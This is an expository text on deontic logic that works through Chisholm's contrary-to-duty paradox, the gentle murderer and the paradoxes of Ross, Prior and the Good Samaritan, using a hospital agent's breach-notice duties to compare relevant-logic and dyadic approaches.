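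## Duties that arise when another duty is broken

Nobody can follow both rules about John's file. The hospital's norms on breach notices look harmless by comparison, because they only add what to do after a leak. Let c be "the record is confidential" and n "the agent sends a breach notice". The norms and the fact of the leak then have these natural translations in SDL:

| | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
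| C1 | The record ought to be confidential | Oc |
| C2 | It ought to be that if the record is confidential, the agent sends no notice | O(c ⊃ ¬n) |
| C3 | If the record is not confidential, the agent ought to send a notice | ¬c ⊃ On |
| C4 | The record is not confidential | ¬c |

C3 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which means its condition is a breach of another norm. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a set of this form in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go.

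Chisholm's four sentences seem to describe an ordinary situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logicians therefore require that the four formulas that translate them be consistent and that none follow from the others.

### The classical translations

The formulas in the table fail the demand for consistency:

1. Oc ⊃ O¬n, from C2 by K.
2. O¬n, from step 1 and C1.
3. On, from C3 and C4.
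4. ¬O¬n, from step 3 by axiom D, which contradicts step 2.

Giving up D does not help much, because steps 1 to 3 do not use it and the two contradictory obligations still lead to deontic explosion.

Rewriting C2 as c ⊃ O¬n, so that O stands in the same place as in C3, would make it follow from C4 alone, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true. For the same reason, C4 implies c ⊃ On, which means that the agent ought to send a notice if the record is confidential.

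The alternative is to rewrite C3 as O(¬c ⊃ n), to match C2. This formula follows from C1:

1. c ⊃ (¬c ⊃ n) is a tautology.
2. Oc ⊃ O(¬c ⊃ n), by inheritance.
3. O(¬c ⊃ n), from step 2 and C1.

The same proof with ¬n for n gives O(¬c ⊃ ¬n), so the rewritten norm no longer favours sending a notice after a leak. Making both changes at once makes both norms redundant:

| C2 | C3 | Problem | What follows about the notice |
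|---|---|---|---|
| O(c ⊃ ¬n) | ¬c ⊃ On | the set is inconsistent | everything |
| c ⊃ O¬n | ¬c ⊃ On | C2 follows from C4 | it is obligatory |
| O(c ⊃ ¬n) | O(¬c ⊃ n) | C3 follows from C1 | it is forbidden |
| c ⊃ O¬n | O(¬c ⊃ n) | C2 follows from C4, and C3 from C1 | nothing |

The second row gives the right result for the notice, but its other drawback is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls the pragmatic oddity. By aggregation, Oc and On imply O(c ∧ n), so the agent ought to keep the record confidential and also send a notice that it has leaked. Nobody at the hospital wants this combined duty, although it is not a contradiction.

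According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, logicians almost universally agree that no combination of a one-place obligation operator O with material implication can express contrary-to-duty norms. They still disagree about whether the remedy is a different conditional, such as relevant implication, or a special two-place operator for conditional obligation.

### The set over relevant logics

With → for ⊃, none of the four sentences follows from the other three, whichever way one writes the conditionals. The three-valued tables of RM3 show this. If Anderson's constant e has the value 0, OA always has the same value as A, so O(c → ¬n) and c → O¬n also have the same value. One set of values therefore covers all four versions:

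| Sentence that fails while the others hold | c | n |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | −1 | 1 |
| C2 | 0 | 1 |
| C3 | 0 | −1 |
| C4 | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, for example, C1 and C4 have the value 0, and C3 has the value of 0 → 1, which is 1. C2 has the value of 0 → −1, which is −1, so it fails.

Over R, the original wording still yields contradictory instructions about the notice, On and O¬n. On follows from C3 and C4 by modus ponens, and O¬n follows from C1 and C2, with K or, as in R.D, without it. With D, the norm set is therefore inconsistent but not trivial. If c and n are both 0, all four sentences hold, but an unrelated proposition with the value −1, such as that the agent deletes every file, is not obligatory.

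Standefer thinks that Goble, who cited Chisholm's set in favour of a relevant base, did not take the idea far enough. Over a weaker logic such as RW or B, without K, the original wording is consistent too. A model with two points, w and u, shows this for RW, and hence for B. Each point is its own partner under the Routley star, only w is normal, and u is the only ideal point for both. The three-place relation holds in four cases:

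- w and w link to w;
- w and u link to u;
- u and w link to u;
- u and u link to w.

Let c and n both be false at w and true at u. The four sentences are then true at w:

1. C1 is true because c is true at u, and C4 is true because c is false at w.
2. On is true because n is true at u. C3 is therefore true, since w is the only point where ¬c is true, and On is true there.
3. C2 is true if c → ¬n is true at u. The only point where c is true is u, and u and u link to w, where ¬n is true. So c → ¬n is true at u.
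4. O¬n is false, because n is true at u.

Since w is its own partner, no contradiction is true at w. Since w and w link to w, whatever follows by modus ponens from formulas true at w is also true at w. The agent ought to send the notice and has no duty not to, as the hospital wanted.

However, this consistency has a drawback. At the model's ideal point u, the record is confidential and the conditional "if it is confidential, the agent sends no notice" is true, yet the agent sends a notice. Any model in which C1 and C2 are true and O¬n is false must contain such an ideal point. Such points are possible because (A ∧ (A → B)) → B is not a theorem of RW or B. C1 and C2 therefore do not imply O¬n in these systems, even if the record has not leaked, so C2 fails to give an agent that has kept the secret a duty to refrain from a false alarm.

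Rewording C2 is a simpler solution, and it works even over R. If C2 is c → O¬n, it no longer follows from the leak, as the table of values shows. The set is also consistent, because if we treat w and u as ordinary possible worlds and read → as ⊃, the principles of R.D are valid and all four sentences are true at w. The agent ought to send a notice after a leak and ought not to send one otherwise.

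In Chisholm's own example, this version doesn't tell Jones early enough whether he ought to phone his neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement on the paradox points out that he would probably phone before setting out. He therefore needs an answer beforehand, but "if he goes, he ought to phone" yields none until he goes, even though he ought to go. The reworded set also still implies O(c ∧ n), because it contains aggregation.

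In Anderson's 1967 system, O(c → ¬n) and c → O¬n are equivalent, so C1 and C2 yield O¬n whichever wording is used, while C3 and C4 yield On. These obligations are e → ¬n and e → n, which together imply e → ¬e and so contradict the axiom of avoidance. Without that axiom the set is consistent, but the agent is still required both to send the notice and not to send it. In the version with a necessity operator, the two wordings are not equivalent, so a designer can choose c → O¬n.

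### An obligation operator with two places

The best-known rival approach, dyadic deontic logic, keeps classical logic but uses a two-place obligation operator. O(B | A) means "given A, it ought to be that B". Bengt Hansson proposed interpreting such formulas with a ranking of worlds from better to worse in 1969, and David Lewis developed the idea in 1974. O(B | A) is true if B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. The unconditional OB is short for O(B | ⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it depends on the best worlds overall.

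The hospital's norms become O(c | ⊤), O(¬n | c) and O(n | ¬c). They are all true under this ranking:

| Rank | Record confidential (c) | Notice sent (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

The best world overall is confidential, the best confidential world has no notice, and the best world with a leak has a notice. The actual world can have rank 3 or 4, so C4 is consistent with the norms. The sentences are also independent. For instance, swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes O(n | ¬c) false and leaves the rest true.

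What the agent can derive from these formulas depends on two principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* defines as follows:

| Principle | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual detachment | A and O(B \| A) | OB |
| Deontic detachment | OA and O(B \| A) | OB |

Accepting both factual and deontic detachment without restriction leads back to Chisholm's contradiction. Factual detachment implies that the agent ought to send the notice, and deontic detachment implies that it ought not to. Most logicians therefore accept one and restrict the other.

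The ranking validates deontic detachment. If the best worlds are all confidential, they are also the best confidential worlds, so whatever is true in all the best confidential worlds is obligatory. Factual detachment fails because the leak in the actual world does not change which worlds are best. The agent therefore has an unconditional duty to send no notice, even though the record has leaked and the rulebook has a norm for this case.

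To make the conditional norm usable, defenders of the ranking accept a restricted form of factual detachment, in which □A and O(B | A) together imply OB. Here □A means that A is settled and nobody can change it any more. In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, the computer scientists Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot insist that A must be objectively settled. Someone who has firmly decided to put up a forbidden fence can still change his mind, so the matter is not settled and the ban still applies to him.

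They also distinguish contrary-to-duty norms from exceptions. Suppose the rules for a holiday cottage contain these norms:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

A seaside cottage owner who puts up a fence breaks no rule. An inland owner who puts up a white fence obeys the norm about colour but still breaks the ban on fences, and must pay any fine for doing so. A logic in which the second norm cancels the first would wrongly imply that he owes nothing. For the same reason, the leak must stay on the hospital's list of breaches after the hospital sends the notice.

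### The gentle murderer

James Forrester published a harder example in 1984. Doe ought not to kill his mother. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He kills her. Let k be "Doe kills his mother" and m "he acts gently", so that killing her gently is k ∧ m. In SDL:

1. O¬k, k ⊃ O(k ∧ m) and k are the premises.
2. O(k ∧ m), by modus ponens.
3. Ok, by inheritance, because k ∧ m implies k.
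4. ¬O¬k, by D, which contradicts the first premise.

Deriving O¬n from Chisholm's set required detachment inside O, which RW and B do not allow. Forrester's argument uses only inheritance and detachment outside O. Since (k ∧ m) → k is a theorem of every relevant logic used here, the argument still works in R, RW and B when → replaces ⊃. A theory over RW or B avoids the contradiction only if it is not closed under modus ponens, and then it need not contain Doe's duty to be gentle either. Under relevant implication, Doe still both ought and ought not to kill his mother, but this contradiction does not make everything obligatory. If k and m have the value 0 in RM3, all the premises hold, but an unrelated proposition with the value −1 is not obligatory.

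The ranking handles this case by placing worlds without a killing first, those with a gentle killing second, and the rest last. O(¬k | ⊤) and O(k ∧ m | k) are then both true, but no duty to kill follows because Doe can still refrain. The ranking also makes O(k | k) true: given that Doe kills, he ought to kill. He could violate this formula only by both killing and not killing. Critics often call this result a fatal flaw, but Prakken and Sergot answer that the formula means only that the best worlds with a killing are worlds with a killing, and that its truth is a fault only if one reads it as an ordinary conditional duty.

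*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) reviews several other remedies that philosophers have tried. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong attributes the problem to how the duty to kill gently is translated into logic. He reads it as saying that there is a killing event and that this event ought to be gentle, so the killing itself is outside the scope of "ought". In 1991, Goble gave up the inheritance principle, so that a duty to kill gently no longer implies a duty to kill. Prakken and Sergot object that someone who must not kill has to be able to infer that he must not kill by strangling.

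Merely switching to a two-place operator is not enough, as van der Torre and Tan show. A designer would like to infer from "Smith should not kill Jones" that Smith should not kill Jones in the morning. This is called strengthening the antecedent: from O(B | A), infer O(B | A ∧ C). The paradox then returns even if one allows the step only when A ∧ B ∧ C is possible:

1. O(¬k | ⊤) implies O(¬(k ∧ m) | ⊤), since not killing implies not killing gently.
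2. Strengthening gives O(¬(k ∧ m) | k), because it is possible to kill without being gentle.
3. This contradicts O(k ∧ m | k).

Hansson's and Lewis's logics avoid the result because they lack this form of strengthening. Van der Torre and Tan propose keeping this form of strengthening but requiring that all strengthening come before any weakening of what is obligatory. This rules out step 2, because step 1 has already weakened the obligation.

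In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan contrast the ranking approach with that of Brian Chellas, who defines a conditional obligation as a strict implication with O in its consequent. Such conditionals allow any condition to be added to the antecedent, and they cannot represent contrary-to-duty norms consistently. A norm of the form A → OB behaves in much the same way, because A ∧ C implies A and the norm therefore yields (A ∧ C) → OB for any C. So if the hospital's rule is ¬c → On, the agent must send a notice even when the police have asked it to wait. Variable sharing does not prevent this, so the designer has to write the exception into the rule.

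### What a ranking leaves out

Prakken and Sergot accept the ranking as a starting point, but object that it does not relate bad worlds to better ones. In one of their examples, a holiday park has three rules, and its management has declared that there are no exceptions:

- There must be no dog.
- If there is a dog, there must be a warning sign.
- There must be no warning sign.

On a natural reading, these rules clash as soon as it is possible to have a dog, because the second requires a sign if there is a dog and the third forbids a sign. Under the Hansson–Lewis interpretation they are consistent, because the best worlds have neither dog nor sign, and the best worlds with a dog have a sign. The hospital would have the same problem if it required a notice after a leak but also banned all messages to patients. A program that checks the rulebook with this logic would not report a clash, although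 it would be obvious to the clerk who has to send the notice.

Prakken and Sergot tried to repair this by ranking worlds according to the obligations they violate. A duty from a more general context counts for more, so that the rule about dogs comes before any rule for people who already have one. But this makes too many rulebooks inconsistent, as a variant about poodles shows:

- There must be no dog.
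- If there is a dog, it must be a poodle.
- There must be no poodle.

The first two rules have the same structure as the gentle murder and should be consistent. Prakken and Sergot think that adding the third makes the set inconsistent, as with the warning sign. But the third rule already follows from the first, because poodles are dogs. So on their view, whether a rulebook is consistent depends on which obligations someone has written down. They sketch a logic that marks the explicit obligations and lets only these affect the ranking.

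Prakken and Sergot's proposal suits norm sets fairly well, since a norm set is a finite list and a program can check which norms are on it. The proposal is awkward as logic, because stating a consequence of a rule can change what the rulebook implies, and one could instead say that the ban on poodles adds nothing. Relevant logic doesn't distinguish stated norms from their consequences either, because a theory contains both.

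Duties unrelated to the breach raise a similar problem. Suppose someone misses a neighbour's party that he was obliged to attend, and his taxes are due the following week. The worlds that were best before the party are now out of reach, and a new set of worlds is best. The Hansson–Lewis semantics does not ensure that he pays his taxes in all of these. For the hospital, a single leak could therefore cancel the agent's duty to make backups. Won, in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, also argues that ordering semantics, now the orthodox approach, still has difficulties with contrary-to-duty obligations, and proposes a dynamic solution.

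### What the agent should do now

If the record leaked yesterday, the leak is settled. Restricted factual detachment then derives On from the ranking, so the agent ought to send the notice. But in Prakken and Sergot's version, what is obligatory must still be possible, so Oc and O(¬n | c) are no longer true. A database that needs the earlier duty in order to record the breach has to attach times to its obligations. It can then contain "on Monday, the record ought to have stayed confidential on Monday" and "on Tuesday, the agent ought to send a notice". This also removes the pragmatic oddity, since the two duties belong to different times.

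The approaches give these answers after yesterday's leak, assuming that theories are closed under modus ponens:

| Approach | Are the sentences consistent? | Is the notice obligatory? |
|---|---|---|
| SDL, original wording | no, and the theory is trivial | yes, and also forbidden |
| R with D, original wording | no, but the theory is not trivial | yes, and also forbidden |
| RW or B with D but not K, original wording | yes | yes |
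| R with D but not K, C2 written as c → O¬n | yes | yes |
| Anderson's 1967 system with avoidance | no, but the theory is not trivial | yes, and also forbidden |
| Ranking, leak not treated as settled | yes | no, it is forbidden |
| Ranking, leak treated as settled | only if the norms have times attached | yes |

A breach that the agent can still avoid needs a different treatment. Suppose an agent is about to disclose a file. It ought not to disclose the file, but if it does, it ought to encrypt it. If the second norm is a relevant conditional whose consequent is "the agent ought to disclose the file in encrypted form", then "the agent discloses the file" is enough to derive a duty to disclose it. This is a bad result, as in the gentle murder case, because the agent could still stop. The ranking gives a better result, since the agent ought not to disclose the file and encryption is obligatory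 only given disclosure.

A designer who prefers relevant implication could restrict the condition to settled breaches and write □A → OB. This works for the breach notice but is useless for the encryption rule. As Prakken and Sergot observe of such cases, once the disclosure is settled, so is whether the agent encrypted the file.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones try to cover both situations by separating what is fixed regardless of anyone's decisions from what is fixed given the decisions people have made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this produces two kinds of obligation. If the agent has decided to leak the record but could still refrain, it *ideally* ought to keep the record confidential and send no notice, and it *actually* ought to send one. The set is consistent because the two duties have different operators. The Encyclopedia objects that the agent cannot fulfil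 both duties, and that Carmo and Jones do not make clear which kind of obligation should guide its action.

*On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) holds that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from this one, not on a perfect world. The hospital's agent therefore needs information about whether it can still prevent the leak, which none of the four sentences provides. A paper that the philosopher Thomason co-wrote argues that Chisholm's example has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how unconditional "oughts" depend on context and how to write conditional ones. Relevant implication helps with writing conditional "oughts" because it keeps them from following from a breach or a duty alone, but the agent's data must show whether a leak is avoidable.

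## Obligations that follow from other obligations

In one classical translation of Chisholm's set, the norm about what to do after a leak follows from the duty of confidentiality alone. This happens because of inheritance, the rule that if A implies B, then an obligation to do A implies an obligation to do B. Inheritance also produces several older paradoxes, in which a sensible obligation implies one that nobody would issue. Basing the logic on relevant implication removes the paradoxes that depend on an irrelevant implication, but most of them remain because they don't depend on one.

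### Prior's paradox

The logician Arthur Prior published his paradox in 1954. Let d be "the agent discloses John's record" and l "the agent deletes its audit log". The hospital forbids disclosure, so O¬d holds. In SDL:

1. ¬d ⊃ (d ⊃ l) is a tautology.
2. O¬d ⊃ O(d ⊃ l), by inheritance.

Von Wright interpreted O(A ⊃ B) as "doing A commits us to doing B". On that reading, an agent that discloses a record is committed to deleting the log. In Prior's example, stealing commits the thief to adultery. Hansen reports in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that Prior commented that ordinary commitments work differently. If a wrong act commits someone to making amends, failing to make amends is a further wrong, but nobody thinks a thief does a further wrong by not committing adultery.

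Von Wright gave up his reading of conditional obligation and in 1956 introduced the two-place operator for it. As van Fraassen (1972) points out, moving O to the consequent does not help on a classical base, because A ⊃ OB is inconsistent with O¬A, A and O¬B taken together.

The paradox disappears when → replaces ⊃. In the RM3 model with e = 0, where OA has the same value as A, let d be 0 and l be −1. Then O¬d has the value 0, so it holds, but O(d → l) has the value of 0 → −1, which is −1, so it fails. Therefore O(d → l) does not follow from O¬d over R.

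But the paradox returns if someone writes the conditional as ¬d ∨ l. This can easily happen, since many theorem provers turn conditionals into disjunctions before searching for a proof. The formula ¬d → (¬d ∨ l) is an instance of addition, which R keeps, so O¬d implies O(¬d ∨ l). Over R, the disjunction is less useful than a conditional, because even if another rule made disclosure obligatory, O(¬d ∨ l) and Od would not imply Ol. That step needs disjunctive syllogism, which R lacks.

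### Ross's paradox

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published his paradox in 1941 as an argument against inferences between commands. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had suggested a way to draw such inferences even though commands are neither true nor false. Their method was to take the sentence saying that a command has been carried out, derive another sentence from it, and turn the result into a command. Ross applied this method to "Post the letter!" and got "Post the letter or burn it!"

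For the hospital, let n be "the agent sends a breach notice", and let l again be "the agent deletes its audit log":

1. n → (n ∨ l), by addition.
2. On → O(n ∨ l), by inheritance.

Relevant implication does not prevent this, because n occurs on both sides of the arrow. Addition and inheritance hold in B.D, the weakest of Standefer's systems, so the paradox arises there too.

Von Wright later called Prior's paradox a variant of Ross's. In SDL he was right, since replacing A by ¬A in OA ⊃ O(A ∨ B) gives Prior's formula. Over R, this substitution no longer gives Prior's formula, because A → B is not equivalent to ¬A ∨ B.

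### Whether the derived duties do any harm

Many logicians see nothing wrong with Ross's inference. According to Hansen, Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen found it no more paradoxical than the inference from p to "p or q". Von Wright called it odd in 1967 but denied in 1983 that it was paradoxical. Kamp, by contrast, considered Ross's paradox and the problem of conditional obligation sufficient reason to abandon deontic logic.

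Hansen thinks that much depends on what OA means, and he describes two readings on which the inference is harmless:

- *Sanction.* OA means that if A is not the case, there will be a sanction. If sending no notice brings a sanction, then sending no notice and leaving the log alone usually does so too.
- *Necessity.* OA means that A is necessary for satisfying all the demands of some authority. If sending the notice is necessary, so is sending it or deleting the log.

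Neither reading implies that fulfilling a derived duty is enough to do what the authority wants. Hansen suspects that the two readings may be equivalent, as they are in Anderson's logic. Real sanctions have exceptions, as Hansen's "usually" indicates, but Anderson's definition allows none, because if ¬n → V holds, so does (¬n ∧ B) → V for any B.

The objection is that an agent can fulfil the derived command "send the notice or delete the log" by deleting the log. Hansen points out that once any command exists, even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many commands derived from it. Derived commands are therefore a poor guide to action.

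Suppose an agent is obliged to send a notice (On), but the mail server is down, so it chooses whatever breaches the fewest duties on its list. If the list includes the derived duty O(n ∨ l), where l means that the agent deletes the log, then deleting the log avoids one breach. O(n ∨ ¬l) also follows from On, and if that is on the list as well, deleting the log and keeping it breach the same number of duties. Whether the agent deletes the log therefore depends on which consequences the theorem prover happened to derive.

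If A implies B, an agent that breaks the derived duty to bring about B has also broken the original duty to bring about A, because A can't be true when B is false. But fulfilling the derived duty does not show that the agent has fulfilled the original one. The defenders of inheritance are therefore right that a designer can use derived duties to look for breaches, and the critics are right that the agent should choose its actions by the norms somebody wrote.

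### The Good Samaritan

The man in the parable ought to help a robbery victim, and the paradox is that there then ought to be a robbery. The hospital's agent has a similar duty to restore files that attackers have locked. Let a be "attackers have locked the files" and r "the agent restores the files". A careless translation of the duty is O(a ∧ r):

1. (a ∧ r) → a, by simplification.
2. O(a ∧ r) → Oa, by inheritance.

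So the attackers ought to have locked the files. Simplification is an axiom of R, and the derivation also works in B.D. If the hospital's norms also include O¬a, the norm set is trivial in SDL but only inconsistent, not trivial, in R.D.

The translation wrongly makes the attack part of what ought to happen, when it is only the circumstance in which the agent ought to act. The formulas a → Or and O(r | a) keep the attack outside the obligation. The killing in Forrester's gentle murder can't be kept outside in this way, because killing gently is itself a way of killing.

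Another version starts from the ban alone:

1. ¬a → ¬(a ∧ r), by contraposition from simplification.
2. O¬a → O¬(a ∧ r), by inheritance.

If attacks are forbidden (O¬a), then so is an attack followed by a restoration (O¬(a ∧ r)). This holds in the ideal worlds because they contain no attacks. But after an attack, the agent can comply with O¬(a ∧ r) only by leaving the files locked. Rewriting the duty to restore files does not solve this problem, because that duty is not a premise of the argument.

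Hansen also discusses Ota Weinberger's paradox of the window, in which someone ought to close the window and play the piano, but perhaps should not play at all if the window is open. Similarly, suppose the hospital's agent ought to encrypt a file (x) and send it (s), written O(x ∧ s). It follows that the agent ought to send the file (Os), although sending it unencrypted would be a breach. On the necessity reading, Os is true but incomplete, and an agent that took it as its whole instruction would send the file unencrypted.

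### Duties to know about a breach

Lennart Åqvist's paradox of epistemic obligation arises from a duty to know something. Let b be "there is a leak" and Kb "the monitoring program knows that there is a leak". The hospital requires the program to know of any leak, and there is one:

1. b → OKb and b are the premises.
2. OKb, by modus ponens.
3. Kb → b, because knowledge implies truth.
4. OKb → Ob, by inheritance.
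5. Ob.

These steps lead to the conclusion that there ought to be a leak. Relevant implication blocks none of them if the logic of knowledge has Kb → b as a theorem. Writing that principle as ¬Kb ∨ b would prevent step 4 over R, but the database could then no longer derive that there is a leak from the fact that the program knows of one.

The paradox needs both the truth of what is known and an unconditional duty to know it, and changing either of these removes it:

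- A duty to raise an alarm does not imply a duty that there be a leak, because there can be false alarms. A duty to believe that there is a leak is harmless for the same reason.
- The two-place formula O(Kb | b) yields O(b | b), which is trivial, but not Ob.
- A duty to know *whether* there is a leak is O(Kb ∨ K¬b). Inheritance then gives only O(b ∨ ¬b).

The last norm suits a monitoring program particularly well. If there is a leak, the program cannot know that there is none, so it can fulfil the duty only by knowing of the leak.

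The stit operator, "sees to it that", also blocks some unwanted derived obligations. Helen's duty to inform John of his diabetes does not imply that she ought to see to it that he has diabetes, because she can tell him about his illness without causing it.

### Restricting inheritance

Since the paradoxes all use inheritance, one could restrict that rule and leave the implication unchanged. Some logics for conflicting duties already restrict it for other reasons. Sven Danielsson proposed a restriction in 2005 to remove the paradoxes of Ross and Prior. It allows the step from O(A ∧ B) to OA only if A can be false both when B is true and when B is false.

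The usual classical derivation of Ross's paradox replaces On by the equivalent O((n ∨ l) ∧ n) and then drops n. Danielsson's rule forbids the second step, because n ∨ l can't be false while n is true. But Hansen shows that one unrelated duty brings the paradox back. Suppose the agent also ought to make a backup (w):

1. O(n ∧ w), by aggregation.
2. In classical logic, n is equivalent to (n ∨ l) ∧ (n ∨ ¬l). So O((n ∨ l) ∧ ((n ∨ ¬l) ∧ w)).
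3. If the agent sends no notice and leaves the log alone, n ∨ l is false. The rest of the formula in step 2 is then true if the agent makes the backup and false if it does not.
4. Danielsson's conditions are therefore met, and O(n ∨ l) follows.

Hansen derives Prior's paradox in the same way and also shows that a stricter version of the rule fails, but his derivation does not carry over to R. In RM3, if n is −1 and l is 0, both n ∨ l and n ∨ ¬l hold but n does not, so the equivalence in step 2 is not a theorem of R. A relevant base could therefore make Danielsson's rule more effective, though there may be other derivations that it does not block.

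Restricting inheritance also blocks inferences that people need. Hansen gives an example of a prohibition and one of a permission. If stealing is forbidden, it should follow that stealing while being a reader of Proust is forbidden. If travellers may bring a carton of cigarettes and three quarts of liquor into the United States, a non-smoker should be able to infer that the liquor is allowed. Neither conclusion follows under Danielsson's rule.

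A logic cannot keep the inference in the Proust example and reject Ross's unless it treats negated conjunctions differently from disjunctions. Let s be "she steals" and p "she reads Proust". The Proust example goes from O¬s to O¬(s ∧ p), which is equivalent, even in R, to O(¬s ∨ ¬p). Inferring O(¬s ∨ ¬p) from O¬s is Ross's inference with ¬s for A and ¬p for B.

### Tagawa and Cheng's strong relevance

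One could also tighten the implication further. Tagawa, Ohori and colleagues (1998) argue in *The Strong Relevance Principle in Relevant Logic* that relevant logics still contain paradoxes, which they call conjunction-implicational and disjunction-implicational. Simplification and addition are the basic examples. The group wanted a logic for knowledge engineering, the design of programs that reason from stored knowledge, and considered ordinary relevant logics unsuitable unless these paradoxes were removed.

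Under their *strong relevance principle*, every variable in a theorem must occur at least once as an antecedent part and at least once as a consequent part. The whole theorem counts as a consequent part. The first half of an implication has the opposite status to the implication itself, and so does a formula directly under ¬ compared with its negation. Everything else keeps the status of the formula it belongs to. Here is how some familiar formulas fare:

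| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| ¬p → (p → q) | fails: q is only a consequent part |
| p → (p ∨ q) | fails: q is only a consequent part |
| (p ∧ q) → p | fails: q is only an antecedent part |
| (¬p ∧ (p ∨ q)) → q | passes |

The last formula corresponds to disjunctive syllogism, which R rejects. The formula passes the test for strong relevance, but strong relevance is only a necessary condition for being a theorem of R. The test still blocks the medieval argument that a contradiction implies anything, because the argument's simplification and addition steps fail it.

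Tagawa and colleagues show that three systems, Rc, Ec and Tc, satisfy the principle. In 2002 Cheng and Tagawa used strong relevant logic to remove paradoxes from deontic logic. Cheng proposed the approach for legal knowledge in *Deontic relevant logic as the logical basis for legal information systems* (2006). With this approach, inheritance no longer leads from "send the notice" to "send it or delete the log", or from "restore the files after an attack" to "there ought to be an attack". The paradox of epistemic obligation remains, because the variable b occurs on both sides of Kb → b. This paradox depends on the meaning of "know", which a test based only on where variables occur cannot detect.

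Lacking the implication from "A and B" to "A" is a serious drawback for a legal database. If a clerk enters "Ann is a member and has a card" as one fact, the implication from it to "Ann is a member" is not a theorem, so a rule about members may not apply to her. Similarly, "the agent disclosed the record and encrypted it" does not imply "the agent disclosed the record", so a program could overlook the breach. Entering each fact separately avoids these problems. Losing the step from a duty to encrypt and send a file to a duty to encrypt it is harder to work around, because lawmakers often put several requirements into one sentence.

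### Ways of fulfilling a norm

Stelzner (1992), in *Relevant deontic logic*, analyses Ross's paradox using the ways someone can fulfil a norm. He represents each way as a set of literals, which are atomic sentences or their negations. "Send the notice, or phone John and log the call" can be fulfilled in two ways, {notice} and {phone, log}. "Send the notice" has only {notice}, while "send the notice or delete the log" has {notice} and {deletion}. Deleting the log is not a way to fulfil "send the notice", which is the natural reason to reject the inference from "send the notice" to "send the notice or delete the log".

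Stelzner defines entailment in terms of such sets and requires the premise to be positively relevant to the conclusion. The resulting logic resembles William Parry's analytic implication of 1933, in which every variable in the second half of an implication must also appear in the first, although the two differ in places. By changing the definition to exclude negative relevance, Stelzner gets two more kinds of entailment and so three kinds of obligation. In each case, something is obligatory if a set of basic norms entails it. This suits a norm set because the basic norms remain distinct from their consequences.

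Kit Fine's *Compliance and Command I* (2018) uses actions instead of sets of literals. It takes the meaning of a command to consist of the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it. This is a form of truthmaker semantics, which explains sentences by what exactly makes them true. An action complies exactly with a command only if every part of it is relevant to complying. Sending the notice complies exactly with "Send the notice!", but sending the notice and watering the plants does not.

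An action complies exactly with "A or B" if it complies exactly with either. To comply exactly with "A and B", an action must combine one that complies with A and one that complies with B. A command B follows from a command A if two conditions hold:

- Every action that complies with A contains one that complies with B.
- Every action that complies with B is part of one that complies with A.

The step from "send the notice" to "send the notice or delete the log" meets the first condition but not the second, because deleting the log is not part of sending the notice. The step from "encrypt the file and send it" to "encrypt the file" meets both. Fine's account avoids Ross's paradox and allows the inference that strong relevance rules out, but it also allows the step that causes the Good Samaritan paradox and the paradox of the window.

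*Compliance and Command II, Imperatives and Deontics* (2018) extends the account to statements about what is obligatory or permitted, and *Compliance and Command III* extends it to commands of the form "if S then do X". The conditional form suits the agent that has to restore files, because the attack belongs in S and only the restoration belongs in X.

In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin agrees that Fine's solution to Ross's puzzle is elegant but offers counterexamples to Fine's treatment of "and". He argues that people can comply with a conjunctive command without meeting the condition that Fine's semantics sets for doing so.

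Fine's account also has trouble with Hansen's example of the reader of Proust. Under Fine's two conditions, a ban on stealing does not imply a ban on stealing while being a reader of Proust, because one way to obey the second ban is not to read Proust, and that is no part of not stealing. An agent that has to recognise special cases of a ban therefore needs another method, such as checking each planned action directly against the original norms.

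*On Logic of Strictly-Deontic Modalities. A Semantic and Tableau Approach* (2020) adds a relevance condition to the operators instead. To be obligatory, A must be true in every ideal world and also have some relation to the normative system or system of values. "Send the notice or delete the log" is true in every ideal world, but it is not obligatory if it has no such relation to the hospital's rules. The standard paradoxes do not arise in the resulting system. But someone still has to decide which sentences are related to the rules, and the designer of a large norm set would need a general criterion.

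### Free-choice permission

Suppose the hospital tells its agent that it may notify John by e-mail or by letter. Most people would infer that the agent may use e-mail and that it may use a letter. The inference from P(A ∨ B) to PA and to PB is called free-choice permission. It is invalid in SDL, where P(A ∨ B) means only that at least one of the two is permitted. It also fails over R. In RM3 with e = 0, PA has the same value as A, so if A is −1 and B is 0, P(A ∨ B) holds and PA does not.

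Adding the principle to either system has absurd results:

1. ¬(A ∨ B) → ¬A, by addition and contraposition.
2. O¬(A ∨ B) → O¬A, by inheritance.
3. PA → P(A ∨ B), by contraposition.
4. P(A ∨ B) → PB, by free choice.
5. PA → PB.

Under the free choice principle, permission to do A or B implies permission to do B, written P(A ∨ B) → PB. Suppose PA is defined as ¬O¬A, meaning that A is not forbidden. Addition gives A → (A ∨ B). By contraposition and inheritance (if A → B is a theorem, so is OA → OB), it follows that PA → P(A ∨ B). Together with free choice, this gives PA → PB, so if an agent may open John's record, it may also publish it. In a relevant logic, the two sides of an implication that is a theorem must share a variable, but PA and PB share none when A and B are different variables. So a relevant logic with addition, inheritance and contraposition can't have free choice as a theorem.

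Ross's paradox seems worse than it is partly because people read "post the letter or burn it" as offering a choice. If O(A ∨ B) allowed a free choice between A and B, Ross's inference from O(A) to O(A ∨ B) would turn a duty to post the letter into permission to burn it. Stelzner's logic blocks this inference, so he can let people choose freely among the ways of fulfilling a norm.

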